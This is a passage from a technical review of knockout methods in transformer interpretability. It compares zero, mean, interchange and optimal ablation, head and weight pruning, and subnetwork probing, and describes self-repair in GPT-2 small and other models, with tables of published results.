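| Head: query and key matrices | an equal-weighted average over all visible positions |
| MLP: output | nothing |
| MLP: W_2, or both matrices | the constant b_2 |
| MLP: W_1 | the constant W_2 σ(b_1) + b_2 |

An MLP with both weight matrices set to zero still outputs its bias b_2 on every prompt. This bias is the replacement r in the general knockout formula, so the intervention resembles mean ablation with an arbitrary constant in place of the mean.

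Even the effect of zeroing a head's output depends on where the biases are stored. The head's value bias adds a constant, b_V W_O, to its output. A programmer can move this constant into the bias that the attention layer adds once for all its heads, without changing the model's predictions. Zeroing the head then no longer removes the constant, so two researchers can zero the same head of the same model and get different outputs. Mean ablation avoids this problem because moving the constant shifts the head's output and its mean by the same amount.

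### How layer normalisation rescales the rest

Before a component reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates from each one and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift, which the following example leaves out. Suppose the stream has four coordinates, head A writes (1, −1, 0, 0) and head B writes (0, 0, 7, −7).

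| Knockout | Stream | Standard deviation | Normalised stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1, 7, −7) | 5 | (0.20, −0.20, 1.40, −1.40) |
| Zero A | (0, 0, 7, −7) | 4.95 | (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41) |
| Zero B | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) |

Zeroing the small head, A, barely changes how later components read the large head, B, but zeroing B makes A's contribution seven times as big, even though A itself is unchanged. If A favours the right name, this alone can raise the logit difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that B's output had counted against that name.

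Patching can also change the scale, but much less than zeroing does if the replacement has about the same size and direction as the original.

### Head pruning in translation models

In model compression, where pruning began, zero is the natural replacement, since engineers can delete a part that contributes nothing.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each head h a mask ξ_h, equal to 1 in the normal model, and set it to 0 to remove the head's output. They tested a translation model whose encoder reads the source sentence and whose decoder writes the translation. Removing one encoder head at a time made a significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations improved.

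To remove many heads together, they ranked them by an importance score that measures how sensitive the model's loss L is to each mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^T\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here Att_h(x) is the head's output on input x. The expression inside the absolute value bars estimates how much the loss would change if the mask went from 1 to 0, so the score is specific to replacing the head's output with zero. Attribution patching uses the same kind of product, but with the difference between the corrupted and clean activations in place of Att_h. The absolute value keeps inputs on which the head helps from cancelling out those on which it hurts. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass per input.

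Using this ranking, Michel and colleagues removed 20% of the translation model's heads without a noticeable loss in performance. They could remove 40% from BERT, a text-encoding model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell sharply when they removed more, so although most heads could be removed individually, they could not all be removed together. Some layers also needed several heads. Keeping only the best head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

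A masked head still does all its computation before the result is multiplied by 0, while deleting a head removes that computation. In the same work, Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads, and the model processed large batches 17.5% faster.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) learned which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for each open gate to the training objective. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of open gates, so they made each gate random during training and penalised its probability of being non-zero. "Pruning" has both its meanings here, since they used gradient descent to find the heads to remove and replaced those heads' outputs with zero.

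"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" reports that pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The heads pruned last tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. With 17 heads left, the model still had every role identified in the paper.

Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed, so this experiment was not a pure knockout. They froze the decoder so that the lost functions could not move there, but functions still moved between encoder heads, and some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. The result therefore shows that a translation model can adapt to having ten encoder heads, but not that the original model relied on only those ten.

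### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) kept the model's weights fixed and learned masks over them. The aim was to improve on probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's activations to see whether they encode properties such as parts of speech. A powerful classifier may learn the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence that the model encodes the property. Masking reduces this risk because it can only remove weights the model already has.

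Each weight has a learned number θ that controls a random mask Z:

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\right)\right), \qquad Z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big)$$

In this formula σ is the sigmoid function, U is a random number between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the mask tends towards 0 or 1. The stretch from S to Z makes the mask exactly 0 when S is below about 0.083 and exactly 1 when S is above about 0.917. Training adjusts θ to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the probability that the mask is non-zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, a 2025 study that uses the same method, rounds each mask to 0 or 1 after training.

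Cao and colleagues could make one mask cover a single weight, a neuron or an entire matrix. They compared neuron masks with a small MLP classifier on BERT, and on copies of BERT whose learned weights they had replaced with random ones:

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Fully random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Masks | 93.39 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Masks | 86.86 | 39.84 |
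| Dependency parsing | MLP | 76.65 | 42.81 |
| Named entities | Masks | 87.94 | 30.83 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.80 | 53.25 |

A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random one. The masks did better by both measures for parsing and named entities, but for parts of speech they also scored slightly higher on the random model.

Unlike a knockout in an intact model, subnetwork probing finds a part of the network that can do the task, which may not be the part the network normally uses. Cao and colleagues trained an output classifier along with the masks, so the subnetwork could solve the task in a way that the full model never does.

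Recent work has made single weights more informative by training models with most weights at zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), pruning such models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning dense models with a similar training loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) ablated weights one at a time and checked how much of each effect a proposed explanation could account for. It found explanations for a substantial share of the remaining weights, far more than in dense models.

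### Deleting a component but keeping its mean

Deletion does not have to mean zero. If a researcher replaces a head's output with a constant vector μ, the model no longer needs the head to compute anything. The researcher can delete all four of its matrices and add μ to the layer's bias:

$$b_O' = b_O + \mu$$

The smaller model gives exactly the same output as the mean-ablated one. A single vector is enough if the mean μ is the same at every token position. If the researcher averages each position separately, the model has to store one vector per position, and the prompts have to be aligned by position. A replacement that varies from prompt to prompt, as in most interchange ablations, cannot be stored in a bias.

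García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used this equivalence to turn circuits into working models. They call their method pruning because it removes components from the model, but they got their best results using mean activations, so in Yu and colleagues' terminology it is a patching-based knockout.

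They started from the problem that circuit-discovery programs slow the model down by intercepting activations while the full model runs. They report that simply deleting everything outside a circuit "yields disastrous results", but give no figures. A likely reason is that a circuit found by patching depends on the activations that patching supplies for the rest of the model, and deletion removes them.

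Their algorithm works backwards from the last layer of GPT-2 small. It ablates one component, measures how much the KL divergence from the original model rises, and deletes the component for good if the rise is below a threshold. It removes whole heads and MLPs because removing separate edges would not speed up the large matrix multiplications that the model runs on. With mean ablation, the average results over five runs were:

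| Task | Components open to deletion | Reduction in size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-letter acronyms | Heads | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Three-letter acronyms | Heads and MLPs | 63.7% | 78.6% |
| IOI | Heads | 28.7% | 100% |
| IOI | Heads and MLPs | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| Later year than the one given | Heads | 32.7% | 100% |
| Later year than the one given | Heads and MLPs | 82.8% | 99.8% |

These sizes exclude the embedding and unembedding matrices. The 144 heads together hold a third of the remaining weights, so a 32.9% reduction leaves only two heads.

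Zeroing worked much worse. On the acronym task, García-Carrasco and colleagues could shrink the model by up to about 20% with zeros before its accuracy collapsed. They attribute the difference to zeros giving later components inputs outside their normal range. On the year task, accuracy under zeroing dropped and then jumped back to 100% in some very small models. They suspect these models answered "99" every time, which always counts as a later year.

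All the IOI prompts came from one template and had the same length, so the means stored in the small models could supply whatever those prompts had in common. A model with two heads and a set of constants may likewise complete acronyms in a fixed sentence but not in ordinary text.

### The IOI heads in a weight-pruned GPT-2

Engineers who compress a model for general use usually check its overall performance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether such checks reveal damage to a known circuit. They made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 small by setting the weights of whole heads or MLP neurons to zero, without retraining. They chose these parts either at random or by magnitude, removing those with the smallest weights. The table gives results for 30% pruning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts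 ordinary text, here a set of simple stories, so lower is better.

| Parts removed | IOI accuracy | Logit difference | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.942 | 11.5 |
| Smallest heads | 51.4% | 0.200 | 23.4 |
| Random heads | 36.4% | −0.706 | 140.1 |
| Smallest neurons | 17.7% | −2.475 | 74.6 |
| Random neurons | 35.6% | −0.896 | 102.1 |

Removing the smallest neurons left the weights of all 26 IOI heads intact, since neurons belong to the MLPs. Yet the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The Name Mover Heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.576 to −1.102. Head 9.6 gave the repeated name an attention weight of 0.650 and the correct name 0.051. The head still copied a name, but changes upstream had shifted its attention to the wrong one.

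Perplexity was a poor guide to this damage. This model had lower perplexity than the one with random heads removed, even though its logit difference was much more negative. Guessing between two names would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 17.7% suggests systematic error. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's claim that accuracy cannot distinguish uncertainty from systematic error therefore seems too strong for this task.

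Their explanation of the reversal also has a problem. They say that magnitude pruning removed the largest neurons, which carried information about names and positions, but their method removed the smallest. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of features, and its error at layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 155.87, which suggests a problem in the early layers. Wang and colleagues had already found that knocking out GPT-2 small's first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, so damage to early MLPs could be the cause. Counting the neurons removed from each layer would help test this.

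Some of the harm may also come from setting the neurons' outputs to zero. A neuron with small input weights can still have a large average output because of its bias, and deleting the neuron removes that average. Repeating the experiment with each removed neuron's average contribution added to b_2 would separate the effect of losing the average from the effect of losing information that varies between prompts.

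Pruning heads had a more visible effect. When half the heads were removed by magnitude, the Name Mover Heads and their backups contributed nothing, and accuracy was 45.7%. According to the text, the S-Inhibition Heads also contributed nothing, but the results table lists them at −7.1% of their original contribution. The pruned heads spread their attention evenly because they had no query and key weights. This inflates the average spread of attention across the model, because the average includes heads that no longer write anything.

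The damage also depended on the task. When the model had to complete a year with a later one, a computation that relies mainly on MLPs, removing the smallest 30% of neurons cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing the smallest 30% of heads cut it to 66.1%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on models before and after weight pruning and found that rarely active features survived far better than common ones.

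## What information survives each knockout, and what damage each does

A drop in performance after a knockout can have two causes. The model may have needed information from the component, or the replacement may have disrupted other components. Performance can also stay the same after a needed component is knocked out, because the replacement may still supply part of what the model needs. Critics of patching worry that it lets circuits pass tests too easily, while zeroing has been criticized for making unimportant components look important.

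Yu and colleagues argue against patching in four steps:

1. A knockout should remove everything that a component contributes.
2. A patched activation closely resembles the original one, so it still carries information about the original prompt.
3. A circuit can therefore pass a patching test with help from parts that are supposed to be off.
4. A vector of zeros carries no information, so zeroing is the most stringent knockout.

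Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues object to zeroing, and so do Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping activations between prompts wherever the explanation implies that a swap should make no difference. The case against zero runs as follows:

1. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components have no particular reason to treat it as neutral.
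2. Zeroing can therefore put the model into states that no prompt would produce.
3. Later components may malfunction in such states, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage.

Wang and colleagues wrote that zeroing gave "noisy results in practice". Yu and colleagues think the circuits failed under zeroing because they lacked essential parts, which the stricter test exposed. Either explanation predicts poor scores under zeroing, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is correct. Both sides could be right, since patching may be too lenient and zeroing too harsh.

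### How closely patched activations resemble the originals

To show that patched activations keep information about the original prompt, Yu and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on the original and corrupted prompts of three tasks. They then compared the two vectors on each edge by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The averages were:

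| Task | Mean ablation | Interchange ablation | Random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement ("Katherine can't help", "herself") | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Factual questions ("The capital city of Canada is", "Ottawa") | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

For the interchange column, they changed "Katherine" to "He" and "Canada" to another country. In IOI sentences, they changed the repeated name to a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Katie gave a drink to". For the last column, they used a completely different sentence. They conclude that edges knocked out by patching may still pass on substantial task-related information.

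An example shows why this does not follow from the similarities. Suppose an edge carries (10, 0.45) when the answer is "Mary" and (10, −0.45) when it is "John", so that the second coordinate encodes the answer. The vectors' dot product is 99.7975 and each has a squared length of 100.2025, so their similarity is 0.996, the same as the IOI figure. But a later component that reads only the second coordinate receives the opposite input. Flipping the first coordinate instead gives a similarity of −0.996 but leaves the encoded answer unchanged.

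The mean of the two vectors, (10, 0), has a similarity of 0.999 with each of them. It is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information about which name is right.

Averaging can also hide large changes. If 98% of edges carried identical vectors and the other 2% had a similarity of 0.8, the average would again be 0.996. In the "Katie" example, the first 9 of the 14 tokens are the same in both prompts. No token can attend to later ones, so every activation at those nine positions is identical, and an average over all positions would be high even if the other five changed considerably.

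The similarities show that patching keeps the context that two prompts share. Even an unrelated sentence gives a similarity of almost 0.6. If each activation were the sum of a fixed part and a variable part at right angles to it, and the variable parts of different prompts were unrelated, the fixed part would account for about 60% of the squared length. Patching keeps that part whichever prompt supplies the replacement, while zeroing removes it.

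Shared context can make a circuit's task easier without revealing the answer. The "Katie" prompt still contains "Mary" and "John", so components outside the circuit can supply these two candidates, leaving the circuit only to choose between them. Wang and colleagues' sentences with three new names help less, because they contain neither candidate.

Patched activations can also leak the answer in this data set. In all 15 templates that Yu and colleagues list, the right answer is the second name. Their corrupted prompts keep the first two names in place, so an activation that encodes the second name also encodes the answer. Scoring the intact model on the corrupted prompts would test for this leak, since patching every edge from those prompts produces the same output. If the model still preferred the right name on well over half of them, the patched activations would be supplying part of the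 answer.

### What zeroing removes in addition

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during the later training of reasoning models, splits a head's output at each token position into two parts:

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

A head's output on prompt x is μ_h + δ_h(x), where μ_h is its mean output over a reference set and δ_h(x) is its deviation from that mean. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both terms.

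Zeroing is therefore stricter than mean ablation in one respect, as Yu and colleagues claim, but the extra part it removes is a constant, like the output of head B in the earlier toy model. They would count that constant as part of how the model performs the task, while Wang and colleagues would treat it as background.

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zeroing to test whether benchmark scores depend on everything a head contributes. It treats a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal. For controlled tasks such as IOI, it considers mean ablation often preferable.

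A zero output can also carry information that later components use. Suppose a head writes 2 when the answer is "Mary" and 0 when it is "John". Zeroing the head on a "Mary" prompt gives later components the input they normally receive on a "John" prompt, so the model may switch to the wrong name with confidence. The same knockout has no effect on "John" prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero arbitrary, although it uses zeroing for its main experiments and repeats them with mean values.

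Zeroing also doesn't always lower a score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, tested its circuit in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a comparison set of heads outside the circuit. On several languages, keeping only the comparison set and zeroing all other heads did best. Zeroing the comparison set did much less harm than zeroing the circuit. The paper suggests that such high scores can come from redundancy, or from removing heads that had interfered with the task.

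### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from a knockout into two effects. The first, deletion, is the loss of information about the prompt that the component would have supplied. The second, spoofing, is the harm caused by the replacement value, which can make the model process the prompt as though it were a different one, or can conflict with the other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

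Their example of the difference has two inputs, two labels, and a model that relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5. If a researcher instead patches in the component's activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The loss, measured by KL divergence, is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second. If the model normally gave the right label a probability of 0.9, the losses would be 0.37 and 1.76.

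Li and Janson also distinguish total from partial ablation. In total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, so it can't carry information about that prompt. Zeros, means and activations from randomly chosen prompts all qualify. Patching from a matched corrupted prompt (matched interchange) is partial ablation, because the replacement can still carry information that the two prompts share. This distinction captures Yu and colleagues' complaint more precisely than cosine similarity does. The complaint applies to matched interchange but not to mean ablation, although both have high similarities in the table above.

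A mean can still leak information if it averages too few activations. IOI prompts vary in length, so there may be only one activation to average at the last position of the longest prompt, and the mean is then that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Li and Janson's account also weakens the claim that zeroing is uniquely unnatural. Components in a network are so closely related that the values of the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron. Changing one component while leaving the rest alone therefore nearly always creates a combination of values that is new to the model, even if the replacement is an ordinary activation from another prompt. Li and Janson consider such a combination harmless if later components respond to the replacement just as they would to the original, however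 unusual the overall state. An ordinary activation can still do harm by making the model answer as if it had been given a different prompt.

One possible way to make zero neutral is to train the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that later components learn to treat zero as a sign of missing information. But this changes the model under study. It also encourages redundancy, since the model has to cope with missing parts, and this makes it harder to trace a behaviour to particular components.

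### Choosing the constant that does least harm

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. Let M(x) be the intact model's output on prompt x, and M_A(x, a) its output when the researcher sets component A to a. For prompts drawn from a task D and a loss function L, here KL divergence, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)$$

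The expected loss at a* is the component's importance. Li and Janson present it as a measure of how well the model could have done on the task without the component.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proves that no total ablation can give a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. A total ablation replaces a component's output with a value drawn independently of the prompt. Let g(a) be the expected loss from inserting the constant a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes it, which is the one optimal ablation uses. The expected loss of any total ablation is an average of g(a) over the values it draws, and an average can't be smaller than the minimum, g(a*). If zeroing a component gives a higher expected loss than optimal ablation does, the excess can't come from losing information about the prompt, because optimal ablation removes all of that information too.

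When the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, the optimal constant is the mean, but in a non-linear model the two can differ. Suppose a component writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the only later component that reads this value squares it, always getting 1. Mean ablation and zero ablation both change the square to 0, which never occurs on any prompt. Optimal ablation sets the value to either +1 or −1, so the square stays at 1 and the component correctly gets an importance of zero.

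There is no formula for a* in a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, so each component requires its own optimisation. The result approximates the best constant and depends on the prompts used to find it.

### Six replacements on the IOI task

Li and Janson applied six replacements to each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, one component at a time. Two of the six are interchange ablations: the random version takes activations from any other IOI prompt, and the matched version takes them from the same sentence with three new names. They measured loss as KL divergence from the intact model.

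| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random interchange | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched interchange | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

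Zeroing did the most damage, on average about 17 times as much as substituting the optimal constant. It did this much even though the padding token at the start of each prompt was left alone as a precaution, which made zeroing milder. Attention heads often attend to that token when nothing else in the text is relevant.

Random interchange was almost as harmful as zeroing, and nearly twice as harmful as matched interchange. Patching from a poorly matched prompt can therefore do about as much damage as zeroing. Li and Janson attribute the damage from random interchange to the variety of IOI templates, which puts unrelated words at the same position in different prompts. In the task of completing a year with a later one, where all the prompts share one template, the loss from random interchange was relatively low.

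For the median component, the optimal loss was 88.9% of the loss from matched interchange, but the average loss from matched interchange was more than eight times the average optimal loss. A few components with very large losses under matched interchange would explain both figures.

These results support the objection that much of the damage from zeroing has nothing to do with losing information about the prompt, but they don't show that the damage is irrelevant. In the toy model, head B's normal output is constant, so replacing it with its optimal constant does no damage, while zeroing it gives a KL divergence of 1.01. Li and Janson would attribute the whole 1.01 to spoofing, because a constant output carries no information about the prompt. Yu and colleagues would count it as the loss of something the model needs. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides define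 a component's contribution differently.

Optimal ablation can also be criticized as too lenient, more so than mean ablation, because the researcher fits the constant to the task. The constant keeps any useful shared context and may add some that the component never supplied. Li and Janson acknowledge a version of this problem for edges. They used one constant for all the edges leaving a component, partly because fitting a separate constant to each edge might increase the model's computational capacity.

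The same idea can replace Gaussian noise in causal tracing, where a researcher corrupts the subject of a factual prompt and then restores clean activations. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise lowered it to 12.3%. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

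The method partly explains the higher peak, because the constant was trained to bring the restored run as close as possible to the clean one. The low figure for the middle layers is more persuasive, since the same training should have raised it too.

### Replacement values for attention neurons

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values on general text and images rather than on a circuit task. They define a neuron as one coordinate of a head's averaged value vector, before the output matrix. They chose neurons at random, replaced more and more of them, and measured how often the model's top prediction was right.

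Like Li and Janson, "Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads" divides the harm from a knockout into lost information and noise from moving the model away from its usual states. It suggests that each neuron has a default value, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that setting the neuron to this value should add the least noise. The paper estimates the default as the neuron's most common activation, or peak. The table shows accuracy after replacing half the neurons in two text generators (OPT and Mistral), a model that fills in missing words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT).

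| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05% | 60.05% | 73.04% | 80.32% |
| Peak | 44.54% | 51.30% | 52.55% | 47.72% |
| Mean | 42.39% | 49.71% | 51.10% | 48.65% |
| Zero | 41.77% | 48.03% | 48.69% | 48.65% |
| Activations from random characters or pixels | 25.97% | 27.01% | 18.57% | 39.29% |
| Activations from random tokens | 27.51% | 26.10% | 24.83% | – |
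| Activations from generated text | 29.90% | 17.93% | 16.10% | – |

The three constants gave similar results, and in most cases activations from another input did far worse. The peak's advantage is small. Across three random selections of neurons, the result for zero in OPT varied by 2.76 points, about as much as the gap between the zero and peak results. At 90% replacement the order changed, and zero did best in RoBERTa, with 11.20% compared with 6.37% for the peak.

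A short calculation suggests why zero did so well here. If a vector has mean μ and total variance σ², its expected squared distance from each replacement is:

- σ² for the mean
- σ² + ‖μ‖² for zero
- 2σ² for an independent activation from the same distribution.

Zero is therefore closer than a random activation whenever ‖μ‖² is less than σ². Pochinkov and colleagues report that most of their neurons are centred on zero, so ‖μ‖² is small. For edges in GPT-2 small, however, Yu and colleagues' random-prompt similarities of 0.56 to 0.60 suggest that ‖μ‖² is larger than σ². Distance does not determine damage, as the cosine example showed, but it may help explain why zeroing can do little damage in one experiment and severe damage in another. Pochinkov and colleagues' result may not extend to MLP neurons, whose activation function skews their outputs positive.

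### Replies and tests from 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 version of their work, Yu and colleagues give a different reason for using zeros. They argue that, for nearly all purposes, a circuit is not worth discovering if it can't operate by itself. They call a patched value "disingenuous" because the edge remains in place and carries something else. This argument applies whether or not patched activations leak the answer. By their standard, a circuit must perform the task without any contribution from the rest of the model, including constants. A subgraph that fails may lack a necessary step in the computation, or only the constants that its later components depend on.

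In their 2026 description of the method, Chen and colleagues repeat the older claim that patched activations retain much of the original information. Bayat Makou and colleagues agree with the critics of zeroing. Their larger models' circuits failed almost completely when they zeroed the remaining edges, and they blame unnatural activations for the failure.

The choice of replacement values sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples add 1 to every sum, a pattern the model should continue. The researchers knocked out the heads they held responsible for this behavior, replacing their activations with zeros, with means from 100 ordinary additions, or with activations from a matching ordinary prompt. With each method, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time.

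Zeroing removed the extra step and left addition intact, which is good evidence against general damage. Many knockout experiments lack such a control. A drop in IOI accuracy, for example, doesn't show whether the model can no longer choose between names or can no longer process the sentence at all.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar comparison in the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to test whether knocking out the neurons for one kind of task harms related tasks more than unrelated ones. The main analysis used interchange, because zeros and means can both produce unnatural activations, but the paper also repeated the analysis with each of those. With means, accuracy fell by 1.8 to 8.0 points on related tasks and by 0.3 to 1.0 points on unrelated ones, whereas general damage would have affected both groups similarly.

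In other experiments, the choice of replacement values changes the result considerably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) knocked out heads in GPT-2 small one at a time, used the results to rank them, and measured the probability that a randomly chosen known IOI backup head ranked above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.753 with means, 0.699 with Gaussian values that matched each head's mean and spread, 0.691 with activations from other prompts and positions, and 0.603 with zeros.

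## How the rest of the model compensates for a missing component

A knockout measures how much the output changes after every later component has responded to the replacement. Some of those responses make up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. This makes the knocked-out component look less important than it was in the intact model.

### Redundant parts and jointly needed parts

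Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. The table shows which knockouts leave the behaviour intact when either component is enough (A OR B) and when both are necessary (A AND B).

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | works | works |
| off | on | works | fails |
| on | off | works | fails |
| off | off | fails | fails |

A researcher who knocks out one component at a time sees only the two middle rows. In the OR case, neither component seems to matter. In the AND case, each seems to account for the whole behaviour, so their effects add up to 200%. Knocking out both together would reveal the OR case, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test, and 487,344 triples.

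*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type of gate, ADDER, and argues that most search methods cannot fully recover OR gates because they work by corrupting a clean run. A circuit that includes only one input of each OR gate can still reproduce the behaviour, so testing for the behaviour does not reveal that the other inputs are missing.

### What the backup heads do

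Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to knock out GPT-2 small's three Name Mover Heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They chose the eight backup heads by requiring an effect of at least 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary.

Only four of the eight had behaved much like Name Mover Heads before the knockout. Two had attended equally to both names and copied both, one had favoured the repeated name, and one had attended to that name's second occurrence and lowered its logit. Both Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the logit difference, lowered it less after the knockout, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. The 5% figure therefore reflects both an increase in output that raises the logit difference and a decrease in output that lowers it.

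Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had taught the model to cope with missing parts. They give no backup result for zeroing.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

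One study used 1,209 factual prompts and knocked out one whole attention or MLP layer at a time at the last token, patching in its output from 15 other prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token, calculated by passing that output through the unembedding. The total effect is how far that logit moves when the layer is knocked out. If later layers depended on the missing one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

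Later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the relation explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the response came from MLPs.

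Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that compensation hides only 70% of an effect, since the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. But compensation can change how components rank in importance. A head that adds 2 to a logit and loses 70% of its visible effect to compensation scores 0.6, below an uncompensated head that adds 1.

The 70% figure comes only from interchange interventions on whole layers, using factual prompts. McGrath and colleagues discuss inserting zeros, means or noise instead, but they tested none of these. They preferred interchange because every activation it inserts is one the model actually produces.

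### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual heads on ordinary text. They ran several models, including Pythia-1B, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, on samples of The Pile, a large collection of training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

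where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head had been adding 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the result of the knockout.

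A few neurons often provided much of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda knocked out one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

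### The share due to layer normalisation

Part of the compensation needs no other component to respond. A head that favours the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output makes the stream smaller, and layer normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. For a head with only the final normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

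$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

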